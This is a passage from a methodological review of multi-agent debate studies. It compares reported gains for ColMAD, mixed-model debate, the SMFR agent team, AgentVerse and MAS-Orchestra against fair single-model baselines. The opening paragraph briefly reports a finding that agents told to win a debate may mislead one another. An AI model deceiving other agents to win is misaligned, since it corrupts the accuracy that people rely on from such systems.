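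In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute debate's failures to the agents' incentives. Agents told to win may mislead one another, and agents told to agree may drop useful objections. Their alternative, ColMAD, prompts agents to collaborate by sharing truthful and informative messages. With pairs of different models, it outperformed earlier debate methods on tasks such as finding errors. This supports their explanation but does not show that ColMAD would beat a vote by the same two models.

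Zhang and colleagues also argue for mixing models. They changed the debate methods so that each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Society of Minds then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. The researchers compare the mixed result with 72.5%, the average of the two models' scores when each gives one step-by-step answer. But according to the paper's scores, GPT-4o-mini alone averages 77.0% with one step-by-step answer, slightly more than the mixed debate. The paper does not compare the mixed debate with a vote across both models.

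The largest gain came from dividing the work among agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the SMFR puzzles to suit a team of agents, and they also designed the team by hand. Each puzzle contains price tables for several companies and the trades of two to six investors, and the task is to find which investor could first, or last, have reached a profit target. One agent works out the structure of the question, others find the relevant prices and do the calculations for each investor, and a Python program coordinates them and picks the answer. With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5%, against 57.0% for the vote, and cost 16% more. With GPT-4o, it scored 22.6%, about the same as the vote, because the model still made mistakes in finding prices and calculating.

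A gain of 39 points is far too large to be chance, but communication between agents may not have caused it. The same people designed the puzzles and the agent team, and the team had a program to coordinate the steps and compare the dates. A fair single-agent baseline would run the same program and have one model perform each step.

External checking raises the same problem. AgentVerse, one of the five debate methods, scored 85.6% on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. AgentVerse could run its programs and use the results to revise them, while the baseline could not. Kapoor and colleagues had already shown that retries with the same kind of feedback can match complex agents on HumanEval.

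### What the re-analysis cannot estimate

The re-analysis cannot show how common real gains are, because of how its studies were chosen. It also cannot measure how much the original papers overstated their results, because the collection includes both the original claims and the later tests for only one of 15 named frameworks.

That framework, MAS-Orchestra, beat sampled baselines by 8.9 points on average in the paper that introduced it, but trailed them by 2.4 points in tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues. The two teams share authors, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The benchmarks and models also changed, and it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the 11-point difference comes from the choice of tasks and how much from the way each team ran the system.

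Most of the comparisons test models from 2024 and 2025 on questions that fit into one prompt. They provide little evidence about newer models, or about long projects in which agents work in parallel with their own tools. They also measure accuracy, so they don't count the time saved when a team reaches the same answer sooner.
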